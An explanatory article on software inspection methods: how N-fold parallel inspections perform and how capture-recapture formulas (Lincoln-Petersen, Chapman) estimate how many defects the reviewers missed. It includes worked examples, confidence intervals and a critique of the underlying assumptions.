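# Independent parallel inspections and capture-recapture estimates of undetected defects

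## Software inspection and the problem of counting what it missed

In a software inspection, several people read a document or program in an organised way to find defects. Inspection doesn't require running software, so a team can inspect the description of a system months before anyone writes the code. People who read the same text separately find partly different defects, and two methods use this. In N-fold inspection, several teams inspect the same document in parallel, in the hope that together they will find more defects than one team would. Capture-recapture, a statistical technique from wildlife biology, uses the number of defects that more than one reader found to estimate how many nobody found.

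A defect is anything wrong with or missing from the inspected item. Older papers also use the terms fault, error and bug. An omission is a defect in which something required is missing. A reviewer is one independent source of findings, whether a person, a team or an AI model.

### How an inspection works

Porter, Siy and Votta (1995), in *A Review of Software Inspections*, describe three steps that most inspections share. In preparation, each reviewer reads the item alone and notes as many defects as possible. In collection, the reviewers pool and discuss what they found, usually at a meeting. In repair, the item's author fixes the defects.

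The best-known version of inspection comes from IBM. In his 1976 paper *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development*, Fagan recommended a team of about four: a moderator (preferably from an unrelated project), the designer, the programmer who codes the design, and a tester. After an introductory talk, everyone studies the material alone. Then the team meets, and one member, usually the programmer, paraphrases the design aloud, covering every piece of logic at least once. When someone spots a defect, the moderator notes its type and severity and the reading continues, because the meeting is only for finding defects. Fagan advised stopping after two hours, when most teams begin to find less. The moderator issues a written report within a day and later checks that the author has dealt with every item. If the repairs changed more than five percent of the material, the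 team inspects all of it again.

Fagan treated solitary reading mostly as preparation and expected the meeting to produce most of the findings. But Porter and colleagues cite several studies in which reviewers found most defects during preparation, and an analysis of 13 inspections in which dropping the meeting would have lost only about 5% of the findings. This matters for estimating what the team missed, because solitary reading produces a separate list from each reviewer, while a meeting merges the lists and lets reviewers influence each other. Some go along with the majority, and some keep quiet about an issue for fear of sounding stupid.

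### Requirements documents, wrong statements and omissions

Much of the research on inspection concerns requirements documents, which state what a system must do, normally in everyday language, before anyone decides how to build it. *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections*, by Porter and Votta, describes the usual check, in which several reviewers independently read all or part of the specification and then meet with its authors. Even short specifications can contain many defects. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, by Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2000), used a 17-page specification of a cash machine with 29 known defects and a 16-page specification of a parking garage with 27. Two 27-page specifications of NASA satellite ground software had between 15 and 18.

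Suppose a bank wants its cash machines to keep a card after three wrong PINs, but the requirements document states that the machine returns the card after the third attempt. This is a wrong statement, and a reviewer who knows the bank's rule can point to it. An omission is harder to spot. For example, the document might describe withdrawals at length but never state what happens to the customer's balance if banknotes jam inside the machine. Every sentence may be true, and a reviewer will notice the gap only by asking what the document should contain.

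Omissions are a substantial category of defect. Fagan sorted defects into missing, wrong and extra, and fourteen of the nineteen sample questions he printed for reviewers of design logic concern things that might be missing. Requirements reviewers also have no earlier specification to check the document against, whereas code reviewers can check code against the design. *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) gives this difference as the reason why requirements inspections often involve more people than other kinds.

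### Why the findings cannot show their own completeness

If a team inspects the cash-machine specification and reports ten defects, the report alone does not show how many it missed. Ten would be a very good result if the specification contained twelve defects, but if it contained forty, the team would have missed three quarters of them.

Fagan measured an inspection by its error detection efficiency, the percentage of the defects originally in the product that the inspection found. The inspection report gives the number found, but Porter and colleagues point out that nobody knows the original total, so any statement about efficiency is an approximation. The length of the list of findings may therefore reflect either the quality of the document or the thoroughness of the inspection.

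El Emam, Laitenberger and Harbich (1999), in *The Application of Subjective Estimates of Effectiveness to Controlling Software Inspections*, cite a literature review in which inspections of code and design documents found 57% of the defects on average. But Briand and colleagues stress that the share varies widely between inspections, so the average is a weak guide to any particular document.

Most organisations have not tried very hard to find out how many defects their inspections missed. El-Emam and Laitenberger report a survey at Hewlett-Packard in which over half the respondents had never inspected anything a second time. At AT&T, some modules went without a second inspection even when data from the first indicated that one was needed.

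### Four ways to judge what remains

An organisation that does want to know has four main options, which differ in what they require and in how long it must wait.

| Way of judging | What it needs | When the answer is available |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with past defect densities | Records from inspections of similar items | At the end of the inspection |
| Tracking defects through testing and use | A record of every defect that turns up later | Well after the project is complete |
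| The reviewers' own opinion | At least one reviewer who will name a percentage | At the end of the reading |
| Overlap between reviewers | Separate lists from two or more reviewers, with some defects in common | At the end of the inspection |

The simplest estimate relies on records of past inspections and assumes that every inspection catches about the same share of defects. Fagan reasoned that if inspections normally catch half the defects and one finds ten in a module, about ten remain. Many organisations that use such records apply a looser rule, treating a count far above the historical norm as a sign of a poor document and one far below it as a sign of a poor inspection. Padberg developed a more careful method that calculates a range of likely totals from past inspections of comparable documents.

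The problem with comparing defect density to a norm is that it assumes documents are about equally faulty. In one of Fagan's examples, inspection found 4 defects in the 128 lines of a module named Echo and 3 in the 195 lines of another named Delta, or about 31 and 15 per thousand lines. Echo may have been twice as faulty, or its reviewers may have been twice as thorough, and there is no way to tell which from the densities alone. El Emam and colleagues observe that the comparison works only if inspections vary more in thoroughness than documents vary in quality. Otherwise teams will reinspect good documents because too few defects were found, and let bad ones through. Briand and colleagues note that fixed limits may also lead reviewers to stop once they have found enough defects to pass.

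The most accurate way to count the defects an inspection missed is to wait and record those that appear later in testing and use. Fagan described a business program of 4,439 statements, written at the insurer Aetna in 1975, whose developers kept recording defects after it went into use. Inspections of the design and code found 38 defects per thousand statements. The developers' own testing found 8 more per thousand, and neither the acceptance test nor six months of use found any. The inspections had caught 38 of the 46 known defects per thousand statements, or 82%.

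Even this total covers only the defects that somebody eventually found. Across more than 100 industrial inspections that Porter and colleagues discuss, 60% of the issues recorded at the meetings had no effect on how the software behaved. Testing will never reveal such defects, so any that the reviewers miss may never be counted. The total is also known too late to help decide whether to inspect the document again before building on it. Tracking is more useful to researchers, who can go back to a document whose later history they know. Briand and colleagues, for example, used NASA specifications whose defects had been found in later phases of development.

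Reviewers can also give their own estimate of the percentage of defects they found. If a reviewer has found 15 defects and believes that this is 75% of them, the estimated total is 20, with 5 still in the document. El Emam and colleagues tried this with 30 professional developers at Bosch Telecom in Germany. Each developer searched one of three C modules for defects and then estimated the percentage found. The modules were 375 to 666 lines long and held 8, 10 and 11 realistic defects, which a colleague had inserted.

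The guesses were surprisingly good. The researchers scored them by relative error, the estimated number of defects minus the true number, divided by the true number. The median was zero, and the middle half of the estimates fell between 25% too low and 21% too high, an error of at most two or three defects in modules of this size. One developer, who normally worked on a different platform, rated the result so poorly that the implied total was far too large. Experience with the language or the application had no detectable effect on accuracy, though 30 people are too few to rule one out. The modules were small, so the same accuracy may not hold for a long requirements document, where a reviewer may have little sense of what is missing. Briand and colleagues also object that a decision based entirely on opinion is hard for others to check.

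The last option uses only the reviewers' findings and how much they overlap. Suppose that two reviewers read a document separately and each reports ten defects. If nine of the ten are the same, the reviewers seem to have found nearly all the defects. If only one is the same, the document probably contains far more defects than either reviewer found, and many may be on neither list. A short formula turns the counts into an estimated total. It requires no historical records or waiting, and unlike a reviewer's impression, the calculation can be repeated by others.

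Reviewers must hand in their lists before the meeting where the lists are merged, and someone must decide which entries describe the same defect. Matching entries can be difficult because, in the specifications that Briand and colleagues used, a single defect could show up in several places and two reviewers could describe it in different words. Two people therefore went through the lists to match them. The method also assumes that the reviewers worked independently and, in its simplest form, that every defect is equally easy to find, though neither assumption is safe.

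### From counting animals to counting defects

The idea is much older than software. According to Krebs (2021), John Graunt used it in 1662 to estimate the population of London, and the Danish biologist C.G.J. Petersen first applied it in ecology in 1896, with marked fish. Biologists catch some animals, mark and release them, and later see what fraction of a second catch is marked. A larger fraction implies a smaller population. Mills brought the principle to software in 1972 by planting artificial defects, now called seeded defects, in a program before testing. If the testers find half of the seeded defects, they have presumably found about half of the real ones too. This holds only if both kinds are equally hard to find, and later critics argued that seeded defects are much easier. Basin (1973) instead used two testers and treated the first tester's findings as the marked animals. It is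 not entirely clear who deserves credit for that step, since *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors*, a 1977 report for the US Air Force by researchers at the Polytechnic Institute of New York, attributes the same proposal to an internal memorandum by M. Hyman. Capture-recapture reached inspections in 1992, when Eick and colleagues at Bell Labs applied it to the lists of defects that reviewers made before their meetings. They did not know the true number of defects in any document, so they could only ask the reviewers whether the estimates seemed plausible, and the reviewers thought they did. Much of the work that followed tried to provide a better test. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, a review by Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues (2004), found that most software engineering studies evaluated the estimates and that experience of applying them was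 still scarce.

### Finding more and estimating the rest

N-fold inspection helps a project manager find more defects by adding inspection teams, which is worth the cost only if the teams find few defects in common. Capture-recapture estimates how many defects remain, and it cannot produce an estimate unless some defects appear on more than one list. If two teams return nearly identical lists, the second has found almost nothing new, but its agreement with the first is evidence that few defects remain. If the lists barely overlap, the second team was worth adding, but the estimate of remaining defects is large and based on only a handful of shared ones.

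## N-fold inspection and what the separate teams found

The N in N-fold inspection is the number of teams. Adding teams should raise union recall, the share of all true defects that at least one team finds. Researchers in Minnesota and Israel tried to measure the increase by giving the same document to between seven and ten teams.

### The procedure

The manager divides the reviewers into teams (teams of three in most of the experiments) and gives every team the same version of the requirements document. Each team carries out a complete inspection, including the meeting, without talking to the other teams. When all the teams have finished, a single moderator collects their defect lists and removes the duplicates, and the document's author repairs everything on the merged list in one pass.

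In their review, Porter and colleagues note that merging the lists takes effort and that the teams may disagree. The teams can instead inspect one after another, with the author repairing the document in between. The second team then cannot duplicate the first team's findings and may see more in a cleaner text, but it has to wait for the repairs. Sequential inspections also leave no overlap for capture-recapture estimates.

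Kantorowitz, Guttman and Arzi (1997), in *The Performance of the N-Fold Requirement Inspection Method*, argue against having nine reviewers meet as one large team, citing psychological research that found teams of two or three to be the most efficient. In a large meeting, a few people talk and the rest stay passive. Some members leave the work to others, and the meeting is harder to schedule. An IBM study by Buck, described by Porter and colleagues, supports the argument. Buck compared 106 inspections of the same COBOL code and found that teams of three, four and five members detected defects equally well. Putting the extra reviewers in a separate team might make better use of them, provided that the separate team finds different defects.

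### Two studies of a railway document

Martin and Tsai (1990) tested the method in a pilot study, reported in *N-Fold Inspection*. Forty software engineers, in ten teams, inspected a requirements document for a typical North American railway's computer system, much as Fagan had recommended. They also recorded any further requirements defects they found later, while specifying and designing the system. Each team found only a small part of what the ten teams found together, and their findings overlapped little. Martin and Tsai concluded that N-fold inspection was cost-effective and might suit mission-critical software. But some defects may have escaped all ten teams, and without knowing the total, nobody can calculate the union recall, the share of all defects that the teams found together.

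Schneider, Martin and Tsai (1992), in *An Experimental Study of Fault Detection in User Requirements Documents*, planted 99 defects in six categories in a document and gave it to nine teams to inspect. The 22-page document described a real-time system for controlling railway traffic. The reviewers were 27 students on a graduate course in software engineering, and the researchers tried to match the teams by background. The inspections took a week and a half and 324 person-hours. On average, a team found 35.1% of the planted defects. Together, the nine teams found 77 defects (77.8%) and missed 22.

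Later accounts mix up the 1990 and 1992 studies. Kantorowitz and colleagues describe the 1990 study as having nine teams and 99 planted defects, but their table of experiments lists ten teams for 1990 and nine for 1992. The nine teams and the planted defects belong to the 1992 study. Kantorowitz and colleagues also report that each team had six hours, but 324 person-hours is 12 hours per student, so the six hours may not have covered all of the work. They add that the 1990 results were reportedly identical to those of 1992, which is hard to interpret if the 1990 study had no known total of defects. They could not plot the 1990 results because Martin and Tsai had not published the data.

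### A costume shop and a missile launcher

The railway study left open whether a shorter document, a different kind of system or less experienced reviewers would change the result. Kantorowitz and colleagues tested this in six experiments with students at the Technion in Haifa. The first of their two documents was a two-page description of an information system for a shop that rents and sells costumes. A systems analyst and an expert in costume marketing wrote it, and the researchers then planted 18 defects in it. The second was a three-page specification, partly written as a joke, for a vehicle-mounted missile launcher that fires without human involvement. The paper reports 17 planted defects in it, but the appendix lists 21.

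All the students attended a lecture on inspection and the types of defect the researchers had planted, then worked in teams of three. Final-year students inspected the costume-shop document in three experiments, with seven, seven and nine teams, and the missile-launcher document in a fourth, with eight teams. Two more experiments used students who had taken only two basic programming courses. The teams had 20 to 40 minutes. A moderator typed their findings into a spreadsheet during the break between lectures and counted only the planted defects, so the results exclude false alarms and any defects the documents' writers had introduced by accident.

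The time limit seems not to have mattered much. One group of final-year students had 20 minutes for the costume shop and another had 40, and their results were roughly the same.

The table gives the average result for one team and the union recall of all the teams. For comparison, the last column shows the union recall expected if the teams worked independently and every defect were equally easy to find.

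| Document and reviewers | Teams | One team | All teams | Independent teams, equal defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railway, graduate course | 9 | 35.1% | 77.8% | 98% |
| Costume shop, final year | 7 | 38.9% | 83.3% | 97% |
| Missile launcher, final year | 8 | 36.0% | 76.4% | 97% |
| Missile launcher, beginners | 7 | 20.1% | 58.8% | 79% |
| Costume shop, beginners | 8 | 22.9% | 62.1% | 88% |

The costume-shop figures for final-year students are averages over the three experiments, taken at seven teams. In every row, the teams together found at least twice as many defects as the average team, so the additional teams did find new defects. The first three rows are surprisingly similar, given how much the documents differ in length and subject. Kantorowitz and colleagues put the standard deviation between these experiments at about three percentage points. The beginners did much worse on the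 same two documents, so the researchers concluded that the reviewers' expertise matters more than the type or size of the system. However, none of the reviewers in the table was a practising professional.

### How little the teams overlapped

Kantorowitz and colleagues concluded that the first costume-shop experiment largely confirmed that different teams find different defects. No defect appeared on all seven lists, and most appeared on fewer than half. No defect appeared on all nine lists in the earlier railway study either, and that paper presented this as support for the claim that parallel teams do not duplicate each other's work.

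These observations prove very little. If a team has a 35.1% chance of finding a defect, the chance that nine such teams all find it is 0.351 to the ninth power, or less than one in ten thousand. With 99 defects, we would expect none to appear on all nine lists, even if the teams' findings overlapped as much as chance predicts. And when the average team finds 39% of the defects, it is no surprise that most defects appear on fewer than half of the lists.

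The nine railway teams together missed 22 of the 99 defects. They would be expected to miss only about two if they had worked independently and every defect had been equally easy to find. The average team missed 64.9% of the defects. Under those assumptions, each additional team would also miss 64.9% of the defects that all the earlier teams had missed, so the share still missing after nine teams would be 0.649 to the ninth power, or about 2%.

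The number of duplicates also suggests that the teams' findings overlapped considerably. Nine teams averaging 35 findings each made about 313 findings in all, but these covered only 77 different defects, so each of those defects was on about four lists on average. If the teams had overlapped very little, three of them would have found nearly all the defects.

Differences in skill between the teams cannot explain the shortfall. Two teams that each find 35% of the defects should together miss about 42%. If one finds 60% and the other 10%, their average is still 35%, but together they should miss only 36%. Unequal teams would therefore have found slightly more than the 98% in the table.

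That leaves two explanations. The first is heterogeneity, where detection probability (the chance that a given reviewer finds a given defect) varies between defects. Suppose every team has a 70% chance of finding each of half of the document's defects and no chance of finding the rest. The average team still finds 35%, but nine teams together will find only about 50%, because the later teams mostly find the easy defects again. The second explanation is dependence, where one team's finding or missing a defect makes it more or less likely that another team will do the same. The teams did not talk to each other, but they had taken the same course and received the same instructions. The totals in the table cannot separate these explanations, and both may be true.

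### The straight-line model

Kantorowitz and colleagues built a model in which heterogeneity accounts for the whole shortfall. For each experiment, they used the fraction of teams that found each defect as a rough detection probability and ranked the defects from easiest to hardest. In the first costume-shop experiment, six of the seven teams found each of the two easiest defects, five found each of the next three, and none found the last three. In all the experiments, the probabilities fell approximately in a straight line from 0.9 to zero and stayed at zero for the remaining defects.

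The model has two parameters. The first is the probability at the top of the line, which the researchers set at 0.9. The second, which they call the level of expertise, is the share of defects that the line covers before it reaches zero. This share is also the union recall that an infinite number of teams would achieve. It was about 0.8 for the final-year students and 0.6 for the beginners.

To derive the union recall, start with one defect that has detection probability p. One team misses it with probability 1 − p, and N teams all miss it with probability (1 − p)^N, so at least one team finds it with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. The union recall is the average of this over all the defects. Along the line, p takes the values between 0 and 0.9 equally often, and the average of (1 − p)^N over that range is (1 − 0.1^(N+1)) / (0.9 × (N+1)). With E for the level of expertise, this gives:

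union recall = E × [1 − (1 − 0.1^(N+1)) / (0.9 × (N+1))]

This formula is easier to work with than the paper's chart and sum over individual defects, and it gives nearly the same answers. For one team it reduces to 0.45 × E, so an expertise of 0.8 gives 36%, close to what single teams of final-year students found.

Suppose a manager has reviewers with an expertise of 0.9 and wants to find at least 60% of the defects. With three teams, the easiest defect has a 99.9% chance of being on at least one list. A defect halfway down the line, with a detection probability of 0.45, has an 83% chance, and one near the bottom, at 0.09, has a 25% chance. The average over the whole line is 72%. But the line covers only nine tenths of the defects and, under the model, the other tenth are never found, so the union recall is 0.9 × 72%, or 65%. Two teams would reach only 57%, so the manager needs three.

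At this level of expertise, the formula is approximately 0.9 − 1/(N+1), so the returns diminish quickly. Four teams find about 70% of the defects, nine find about 80%, and 19 find about 85%, but the share never reaches 90%, however many teams are added.

The expertise value of 0.9 is a guess. Kantorowitz and colleagues reasoned that students reach 0.6 after one year and 0.8 after three, so professionals are probably between 0.8 and the maximum of 1.0. They considered this good enough for a quick decision, since the cost of an undetected defect is also hard to estimate. For a more precise answer, they recommended planting representative defects in the actual document to measure the reviewers' expertise.

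They also judged that the model fitted their results well. It does for single teams of final-year students, but it underestimates how much large numbers of teams find. With an expertise of 0.8, the formula gives 69% for seven teams, but the costume-shop teams found 83%. For nine teams it gives 71%, but the railway teams found 78%. For the beginners who inspected the missile launcher, it gives 27% for one team, which is too high, and 52% for seven, which is too low.

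Part of the problem is that the model treats the share of teams that found a defect as its true detection probability. If one team in seven found a defect, the model predicts that seven teams will all miss it about a third of the time, even though one of the seven real teams found it. In the first costume-shop experiment, the teams found 15 of the 18 defects. The researchers' own method for estimating the level of expertise from the results would put it at 15/18, or 0.83. Under the model, it would then take infinitely many teams to find what seven had already found.

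### Is there a ceiling?

An expertise below 1.0 implies that reviewers of that kind cannot find some defects, however many teams the manager adds. Seven or nine teams are too few to show that such defects exist. If each team has a 10% chance of finding a defect, there is a 48% chance that seven teams all miss it and a 39% chance that nine do. Some of the defects that no team found may therefore have been difficult rather than impossible to find.

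A line without a ceiling fits the costume-shop results at least as well. If detection probability falls linearly from 0.78 for the easiest defect to zero for the hardest, one team should find 39% of the defects and seven should find 84%. The actual results were 38.9% and 83.3%. A line fits the railway results less well. If it is matched to the average team's result, it predicts that nine teams would find 86% of the defects, but they found 78%. The railway document probably contained more defects that these students had little or no chance of finding.

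So the experiments do not establish whether the ceiling for final-year students is 80%, 100% or something in between. This matters to a manager whose teams have found 78% of the defects. If the ceiling is 80%, more teams of the same kind would find almost nothing new, and the manager would need a different kind of reviewer. If there is no ceiling, more teams would keep finding defects, but slowly. Later models for three or more reviewers also let detection probability vary, without requiring it to follow a straight line.

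### Omissions

Of the 18 defects in the costume-shop document, 11 were omissions and seven were contradictions. A careful reader can find a contradiction by comparing two lines. For example, line 6 requires a list of customers ordered by the age of their children, but line 10 says the system will store only names and addresses. Comparing lines would not reveal that the document never mentions backups or explains how to register the shop's initial stock.

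The three defects that all seven teams missed in the first costume-shop experiment were numbers 11, 14 and 17. If the paper's figure and appendix use the same numbering, all three were omissions. The document did not define any online help or the contents of an invoice, and it did not separate seasonal costumes from the rest of the stock. This is weak evidence that omissions are harder to find, because 11 of the 18 defects were omissions, and three defects picked at random would all be omissions about one time in five.

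By contrast, four of the five easiest defects, those that at least five teams found, were contradictions, which would happen by chance only about one time in twenty. The fifth, number 13, was an omission: the document did not define the contents of an order. Five teams noticed this, but oddly, no team noticed the same gap for invoices. Perhaps the numbering does differ, or teams that had complained about orders saw no need to repeat the complaint.

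Kantorowitz and colleagues discarded another experiment, in which the instructor had not explained that the students should look for missing information and missing functions. The students found only a few defects of these kinds. Because all the teams had heard the same incomplete instructions, more teams from the same class would probably have missed the same kinds of defects.

The researchers had a good reason to leave this experiment out, since they wanted to measure reviewers who knew their task. But the published figures therefore describe students who had just heard a lecture about the types of defect they were about to look for, an advantage that reviewers on a real project don't have. A manager could, however, give the teams different instructions. Porter and colleagues summarise an experiment with 48 graduate students that suggests this could help. Reviewers with detailed procedures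 for particular classes of defect found more of those defects than reviewers with a general checklist or no aid, and no fewer of the others.

### The cost of adding teams

The nine teams in the railway study spent 324 person-hours, or 36 per team. The average team found about 35 defects, so a single inspection took roughly one hour per defect. The other eight teams spent 288 hours and added 42 defects, or nearly seven hours for each. Under the model, the time per additional defect keeps rising as teams are added. For a document with 99 defects, teams that need 36 hours each, and an expertise of 0.9, the fourth team would add about five defects at seven hours each, and the tenth would add less than one, at a rate of 40 hours per defect.

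Kantorowitz and colleagues advise the manager to compare the cost of three teams with the damage that the 65% of defects they find would otherwise cause, and then to repeat the comparison for other numbers of teams. Repeating it is important because the first two teams would have found 57% of the defects without the third, so the third team is justified only if finding the additional 8% is worth its cost.

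Seven hours may still be worth spending, because defects become more expensive to correct the later they are found. Kantorowitz and colleagues cite estimates by Fairley that correcting a requirements defect costs five times as much at the design stage as during requirements analysis, and 100 to 200 times as much once the program is in use. But Porter and colleagues object to calculations that assume every defect found in an inspection would otherwise have reached the customer, because testing would have caught some of them. They also note that inspections are already expensive. A typical release of AT&T's 5ESS telephone switch needed about 1,500 inspections with four or more participants each, and they estimate that inspections lengthened the development of one release from 60 to 70 weeks. Few organisations would want to multiply that effort by five or nine. Porter and colleagues thought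 the expense might be acceptable for critical systems if the teams found significantly more defects.

A less labor-intensive option is to divide the same number of people into smaller teams. Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997), in *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections*, tested this at Lucent Technologies on a project to develop a compiler for the 5ESS switch. Over 18 months, 11 experienced developers and a few stand-ins carried out 88 code inspections. The researchers randomly assigned each piece of code to one or two teams of one, two or four reviewers. They didn't know how many defects the code contained, so they compared the number found per thousand lines.

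Two teams of two found no more defects than one team of four or one team of two. Two reviewers did find more than one, but it made no difference whether they worked as a team or separately. The effort depended on the total number of reviewers, not on how they were divided. The 1995 review, written before the experiment ended, reported that two teams of two did better than one team of four, but the final results did not show that advantage.

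This is puzzling because the paired teams found almost no defects in common, which should be ideal for N-fold inspection. They probably overlapped so little because there were few defects to find. A typical piece of code had about 300 lines, and the inspections found a median of 12 true defects per thousand lines, or three to four per piece. Two teams that find one or two defects each will rarely find the same ones, even if they search in the same way, so the lack of overlap is poor evidence that the teams complement each other.

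The Lucent experiment does not contradict the gains from nine teams in the railway study, because it covered code rather than requirements and never used more than two teams. It does suggest that those gains came from using more people rather than from dividing them into small teams. Two teams working in parallel took no more calendar days than one, whereas repairing the code between two inspections by two-person teams raised the median wait from about 10 working days to 20. The researchers stopped using that arrangement early because it took too long.

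## Estimating the total from two reviewers

### From marked fish to shared defects

Suppose a biologist catches 12 fish in a pond, marks them and puts them back. After the fish have had time to mix, the biologist catches 10 and finds marks on 6. If this second catch is typical of the pond, the 12 marked fish are about 60% of the total, so the pond contains about 20 fish.

The calculation assumes that the marked share of the second catch equals the marked share of the whole population:

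overlap / second count = first count / total

Solving for the total gives the Lincoln-Petersen estimate:

estimated total = first count × second count / overlap

For a document, the first reviewer's list takes the place of the marked fish. Suppose reviewer A finds 12 defects in a specification. Reviewer B, working separately, finds 10, including 6 that A also found. The estimated total is 12 × 10 / 6 = 20. The two lists contain 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different defects, so about 4 remain undetected. The order of the reviewers doesn't affect the estimate.

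El-Emam and Laitenberger reach the same formula by sorting the defects into four groups:

| | B found it | B missed it |
|---|---|---|
| A found it | 6 | 6 |
| A missed it | 4 | unknown |

B found half of the defects that A found. If B's chance of finding a defect does not depend on whether A found it, B should also have found half of the defects that A missed. B found 4 of those, so there should be another 4 that neither reviewer found. In general, the estimated number of remaining defects is the number only A found, times the number only B found, divided by the overlap.

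### Chapman's correction

With small counts, the Lincoln-Petersen estimate is too high on average, because it divides by the overlap. If A and B had shared 5 defects instead of 6, the estimate would rise by 4, to 24. If they had shared 7, it would fall by only 2.9, to 17.1. If a document contains 20 defects, and chance alone decides which 12 A finds and which 10 B finds, the estimate would average 20.8 over many repetitions.

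The statistician D. G. Chapman proposed a correction in 1951:

estimated total = (first count + 1) × (second count + 1) / (overlap + 1) − 1

For A and B, Chapman's estimate of the total is 13 × 11 / 7 − 1 = 19.4, which leaves an estimated 3.4 defects undetected. Over the same repetitions, Chapman's estimate would average exactly 20.

According to *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors*, the correction removes the bias completely only if the two counts add up to at least the true total. Here they add up to 22, so the condition holds. When the counts add up to less than the true total, Chapman's estimate is too low on average. For example, if a program contains 20 errors and two people find 4 and 5 of them, the estimate averages 16.9. *Two-Way Capture-Recapture Methods with Emphasis on the Bootstrap* therefore examines a version of Chapman's formula with a further correction for bias.

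### How wide a range the numbers leave

A single estimate can still be imprecise after the bias is removed. If the document contains 20 defects and the reviewers find 12 and 10, they will have exactly 6 in common, the overlap that gives a Lincoln-Petersen estimate of 20, only 35% of the time. In 98% of cases the overlap will be between 4 and 8, which gives estimates from 30 down to 15.

The overlap is also a whole number, so the estimate moves in jumps. *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors* gives the example of a program with 100 errors in which two people find 25 each. An overlap of 6 gives an estimate of 104, and an overlap of 7 gives 89. The jumps become proportionally smaller as the numbers grow. With 10,000 errors and two lists of 1,000, one more or one fewer shared error changes the estimate by only about 1%.

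A confidence interval shows which totals are compatible with the overlap. To calculate one, imagine an urn with one ball for each defect, in which the 12 that A found are red. B's review is like drawing 10 balls blindfolded. If the urn holds N balls, the chance that exactly m of the 10 are red is

C(12, m) × C(N − 12, 10 − m) / C(N, 10)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With 40 defects in the document, we would expect the reviewers to share 3, and they would share 6 or more only 2.6% of the time. With 41 defects, the chance falls to 2.2%. A 95% interval leaves out totals under which an overlap this large, or this small, has a chance below 2.5%, so it stops at 40. At the lower end, the total cannot be less than the 16 defects already found. If 16 were the true total, an overlap of 6 would still have a chance of about 12%, so the interval includes it.

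The interval for A and B therefore runs from 16 to 40, so the reviewers may have found anywhere from 40% to all of the defects, with up to 24 remaining. Such a wide interval is a poor basis for deciding whether the document is ready. *A criticism on the capture-and-recapture method for software reliability assurance* (1995) objects that most of the literature on software testing gave a single estimate without an interval, even though deciding to stop testing requires confidence that the number of remaining bugs is below some limit.

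Longer lists with more shared findings narrow the range. *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors* recommends planning for this from a rough guess of the total. If a program has about 150 errors and the estimate can be off by about 30, two people should each find about 45, which would give them about 13 in common. Many specifications, including those that Briand and colleagues used, do not contain enough defects for lists that long.

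### When the reviewers share one defect or none

The table keeps the lists at 12 and 10 defects and changes only the overlap.

| Shared defects | Different defects found | Lincoln-Petersen | Chapman | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 14 | 15 | 14.9 | 14 to 23 |
| 6 | 16 | 20 | 19.4 | 16 to 40 |
| 4 | 18 | 30 | 27.6 | 19 to 90 |
| 2 | 20 | 60 | 46.7 | 25 to 460 |
| 1 | 21 | 120 | 70.5 | 31 to about 4,750 |
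| 0 | 22 | none | 142 | 44 upwards |

When the reviewers share only one defect, the Lincoln-Petersen estimate depends heavily on that match. If someone decides that a second pair of entries also describes a single defect, the estimate halves, for example from 120 to 60.

If one reviewer finds 10 defects and the other finds 12, with none in common, the Lincoln-Petersen formula divides by zero. *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors* avoids this by counting a zero overlap as half a shared error, which gives an estimate of 240 defects. Chapman's formula gives 142. The estimates differ only because the formulas handle zero overlap differently. Still, if the reviewers worked independently and every defect was equally easy to find, a total below 44 is unlikely, so at least half of the defects probably remain undetected.

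That conclusion depends on the lists being reasonably long. If two reviewers find one defect each and the two defects are different, Chapman's formula gives 2 × 2 / 1 − 1 = 3, even if the document contains a hundred defects. The estimate would then look reassuring only because both reviewers had missed almost all of them.

El-Emam and Laitenberger show how quickly this problem appears as reviewers get worse. They simulated inspections of a document with 30 defects, running each combination of reviewers and defects 1,000 times. When all the defects were equally easy to find and each reviewer had a 72% chance of finding each one, the two reviewers always had at least one defect in common. They had none in common in 62 of the 1,000 inspections when that chance was 30%, in 282 at 20%, and in 971 at 3%. Chapman's formula always gave an estimate, but at 3% its median estimate was 2 defects instead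 of 30.

### What the estimate assumes

Both reviewers must look for the same fixed set of defects, so they must read the same parts of the same version of the document, with no repairs in between. Briand and colleagues consider this assumption valid for inspections because everyone usually reads the same item. It is harder to satisfy in debugging. *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors* notes that two people who correct errors as they find them may introduce new ones, and may eventually end up with two quite different programs.

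The reviewers must also work independently. Suppose A tells B about two defects that B would otherwise have missed. B's list grows to 12 and the overlap to 8, so the estimated total falls from 20 to 18. The two lists still contain 16 different defects, so the estimated number of undetected defects falls from 4 to 2. Dividing up the work has the opposite effect. If A looks for contradictions and B looks for omissions, they will have few findings in common and the estimate will be too high. Keeping reviewers apart does not guarantee independence, because people with the same training may overlook the same things.

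The formula assumes that a given reviewer is equally likely to find any of the defects, but it allows the reviewers to differ in skill. In the example, A found 6 of B's 10 defects and B found 6 of A's 12, which suggests that A finds about 60% of all defects and B about 50%. The formula does not allow for defects that differ in difficulty, such as an obvious contradiction and a missing requirement that almost nobody would notice. If both reviewers mostly find the same easy defects, the overlap will be large and the estimate too low. Some models for three or more reviewers try to correct for this.

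Someone must then match the two lists correctly. If A and B describe a shared defect so differently that nobody notices the match, the overlap falls from 6 to 5 and the estimate rises from 20 to 24. The number of apparently different findings rises to 17, so 7 defects seem to remain instead of 4. Treating two different defects as the same one lowers the estimate to 17.1, with about 2 remaining.

Finally, every finding must be a real defect. A false alarm usually appears on only one reviewer's list, so it adds to that reviewer's count but not to the overlap. If 2 of A's 12 findings are false alarms that B did not report, the estimate should be 10 × 10 / 6, or 16.7, instead of 20.

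A confidence interval does not account for any of these errors, and larger counts can make this worse by narrowing the interval around the wrong number. Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues (2026), in *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization*, applied both formulas to a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis to estimate how often one file uses something defined in another. For a sample of 1,000 files, one list was an index built from the compiled proof, which recorded 74,660 uses, and the other came from a simple text search, which reported 14,704. Of the search results, 18% were false matches, which raised the estimated total to about 91,300. The narrow 95% interval, from 90,654 to 91,930, did not contain the true number.

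### Planted defects instead of a first reviewer

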